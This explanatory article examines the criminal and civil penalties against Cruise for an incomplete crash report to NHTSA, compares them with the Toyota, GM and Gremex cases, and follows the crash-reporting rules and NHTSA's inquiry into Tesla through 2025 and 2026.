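Cruise's $500,000 criminal fine was the ordinary maximum for an organization charged with one felony, under the sentencing provisions in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Prosecutors did show leniency by sparing the company a conviction.

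Prosecutors could have raised the maximum fine by charging more counts, because the limit applies to each count. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2005) gives the example of an organization convicted of three felonies, which could be fined up to $1.5 million. A second count for the ten-day report would have doubled Cruise's maximum to $1 million.

A court can also impose a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or what others lost, unless calculating the amount would unduly complicate sentencing. This rule would have been hard to apply to Cruise. The crash, not the report filed the next day, caused the pedestrian's injuries, and Cruise's gain from the incomplete report is difficult to estimate because NHTSA already had the full video.

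Cruise paid California's utilities commission a much smaller sum, $112,500, to settle allegations that it had covered up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

### Why Toyota and General Motors paid far more

Cruise's penalties were much smaller than those in two earlier settlements with carmakers. Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion in 2014, and GM, Cruise's parent, agreed to pay $900 million in 2015. Both companies signed deferred prosecution agreements, as Cruise did, and both had kept safety information from NHTSA.

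But they had also deceived the people who bought their cars. Toyota assured customers in 2009 that it had dealt with the root cause of unintended acceleration. According to the Justice Department, it knew that some cars it had not recalled were just as prone to trapping the gas pedal under a floor mat, and it was also hiding a second fault from NHTSA, a gas pedal that could stick. Its leaders canceled a planned change to the pedal and told staff not to mention the cancellation in writing.

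GM concealed an ignition switch defect for about 20 months. Its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the defect could disable airbags, but GM did not tell NHTSA until February 2014. The rules gave it five days. Meanwhile, dealers sold used cars with the switch under GM safety certifications. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by the time of the settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and its recall had grown to more than 2 million vehicles.

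Cruise omitted one event from its reports on one crash for a month, but it sent NHTSA a video of that event on the first day. Cruise ran a taxi service, so it had no car buyers to mislead.

The government also used a different legal route to collect from Toyota and GM. Prosecutors charged Toyota with one felony and GM with two, so at the ordinary limit their fines would have been $500,000 and $1 million. The larger sums came through forfeiture, in which a company surrenders money to the government, under civil suits filed alongside the criminal cases. Toyota and GM had sold cars while misleading buyers, whereas Cruise's false record brought in no comparable money. Toyota's employees had boasted internally that an earlier, limited recall of floor mats avoided more than $100 million in costs.

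The ship manager Gremex is a closer comparison because it also admitted giving a federal agency false records. It agreed to a $1.75 million fine and four years' probation, according to Gibson Dunn. But its plea also covered the illegal discharge that those records hid.

### Whether the penalties were large enough to deter

Even without the comparison with Toyota, Cruise's penalties were arguably too small to deter other companies. A robotaxi company that reports something as alarming as the dragging might have to ground its cars or lose its permits, and either could cost far more than $2 million.

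Daily penalties are also weakest in the first days after a crash, when NHTSA most needs candor, because they have hardly begun to grow. If Cruise had corrected its one-day report after a week, the maximum under the calculation above would have been only $184,205. This sensibly rewards a company for correcting itself quickly, but it also means a company pays little for a short delay.

The other terms of the settlements arguably mattered more than the money. NHTSA obtained two years of regular reports on Cruise's driving, and prosecutors obtained an admission and could revive the charge if Cruise broke its promises. Martha Boersch, who led the criminal division of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, used the announcement to address the whole industry, saying that companies that want to share the roads "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators".

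Cruise also lost much more outside the two settlements. The pedestrian reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. TTNews reported that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off a quarter of its staff. These losses followed from the crash, the suspension of Cruise's California permits and the loss of trust in the company, not from the federal penalties. They may deter other companies more than any fine, but no one can say how much of the damage came from the two incomplete reports.

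Having to admit a federal crime probably deters a company that still needs permits and public trust more than a $2 million payment does. But it deters companies only if they expect prosecutors to bring such cases. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pamela Bondi, told federal prosecutors to concentrate on immigration, drug cartels and transnational crime, and Gibson Dunn doubted that corporate enforcement would remain as high a priority. The argument based on oversight had weakened even earlier, because Cruise was about to stop operating.

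### After General Motors closed the robotaxi business

On December 10, 2024, less than four weeks after the criminal settlement, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It then absorbed Cruise into its own work on driver assistance and automation.

Little of Cruise's reporting to NHTSA was due before GM gave up the robotaxi business. Cruise owed its plan for better crash reporting and its first report on the scale of its operations by November 25. The first regular reports on software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks were due after GM's exit, on December 25 unless the two sides had agreed on other dates.

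NHTSA could still enforce the order after the closure and merger because its successor clause also bound GM. If GM had put Cruise's robotaxis back on the road during the order's term, it could hardly have argued that the reporting duties had ended with Cruise. The release from civil penalties also covered Cruise's successors.

But most of the regular reports lost their purpose. Without a robotaxi service, Cruise had no passenger operations to break down by zip code and no expansion to judge against its benchmarks. The final report, due by June 28, 2026, was meant to assess how safely the ADS had performed over the two years and explain how Cruise would evaluate its operations afterwards, but it had little left to cover. The plan for better crash reporting had also been written on the expectation that Cruise would continue to have crashes to report.

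The order's base term ended on September 26, 2026. NHTSA could extend it up to September 26, 2027, but only if it gave Cruise written reasons by August 27, 2026. Unless NHTSA extended it, the order has expired, and Cruise has its release if it paid the penalty. An extension seems unlikely because NHTSA would have had to explain why a company with no robotaxis needed another year of supervision.

The criminal agreement lasts longer, with a three-year term that, counted from mid-November 2024, runs to mid-November 2027. It has almost a year to go unless prosecutors have ended it early. Cruise LLC, which signed the agreement, still exists as a legal entity, since it was defending an investors' suit in a Michigan federal court in September 2026, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

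The closure affected some terms of this agreement more than others. A safety compliance program and yearly reports on it mean little at a company that no longer runs a taxi service. The duty to cooperate with investigators and the prosecutors' power to revive the charge do not depend on having cars on the road. The threat of prosecution is weaker against a company with no business to lose, though a conviction would still embarrass GM.

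It is less clear whether GM itself made any promises to the prosecutors. Gibson Dunn counted nine corporate criminal settlements in 2024 that parent companies signed without being defendants. The U.S. Attorney's Office did not name GM as a party when it announced Cruise's agreement.

### The reporting duty since 2025

The reporting duty that Cruise violated remained in force after its robotaxi business ended. In April 2025 NHTSA issued an amended Standing General Order that runs for three years from the date of issue. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, there had been speculation at the start of the Trump administration that the agency would repeal the order. In 2026 NHTSA applied to renew its approval to collect the reports.

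The amended order gives companies five days to report crashes that they previously had to report within one. They no longer have to file an update on the tenth day, but must file one within a month of learning something materially new or different. NHTSA said it wanted to keep the safety benefits of reporting "while reducing unnecessary burdens".

A crash like the one in October 2023 would still have to be reported, because the order covers any crash in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian while an ADS is engaged. The form still has a narrative field, companies must give NHTSA whatever required information they have when the report is due, and an incomplete answer can still bring penalties. A company that knew its car had dragged someone would therefore very probably still have to report the dragging.

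The longer deadline in the 2025 order would have removed Cruise's best excuse, that it was rushed. Its first report would have been due on October 7, the day after *Forbes* reported the dragging, and the company would have had days to compare the draft with its own engineers' findings.

Without the ten-day report, however, companies no longer have to look at every serious crash report a second time, an opportunity Cruise wasted. The new rule requires a company to update a report when it receives new information, but Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed. The requirement to correct errors would matter more in such a case, but it applies only once the company realizes that the report is wrong.

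The change would also reduce the possible penalty. The daily maximum under the 2025 order is $27,874. As another illustration, one incomplete report filed on October 7 and corrected on November 3 would produce 27 daily violations and a maximum penalty of $752,598. That is about half the figure for Cruise, which had to file two reports.

NHTSA has continued to enforce its crash-reporting requirement, and its best-known target since Cruise is Tesla. The agency opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reports on August 19, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although it generally had to file within one or five days of learning of them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

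NHTSA questioned that explanation in a letter of September 25, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency listed about 120 reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash and why the company had taken so long to report it. It also asked for a history of relevant system outages since August 2021 and a list of any crashes that customers had told Tesla about but the company had never reported. Tesla had until November 6, 2025 to answer.

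Tesla's case concerns driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, and is mainly about late reports. But NHTSA is also checking whether the reports contain "all the required and available data", which Cruise's reports did not. Tesla's penalties could be far larger than Cruise's. If 120 reports had each been 60 days late, penalties at the daily maximum in NHTSA's letter would total about $200 million, above the $139 million cap for a related series of violations. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a penalty or any other result.
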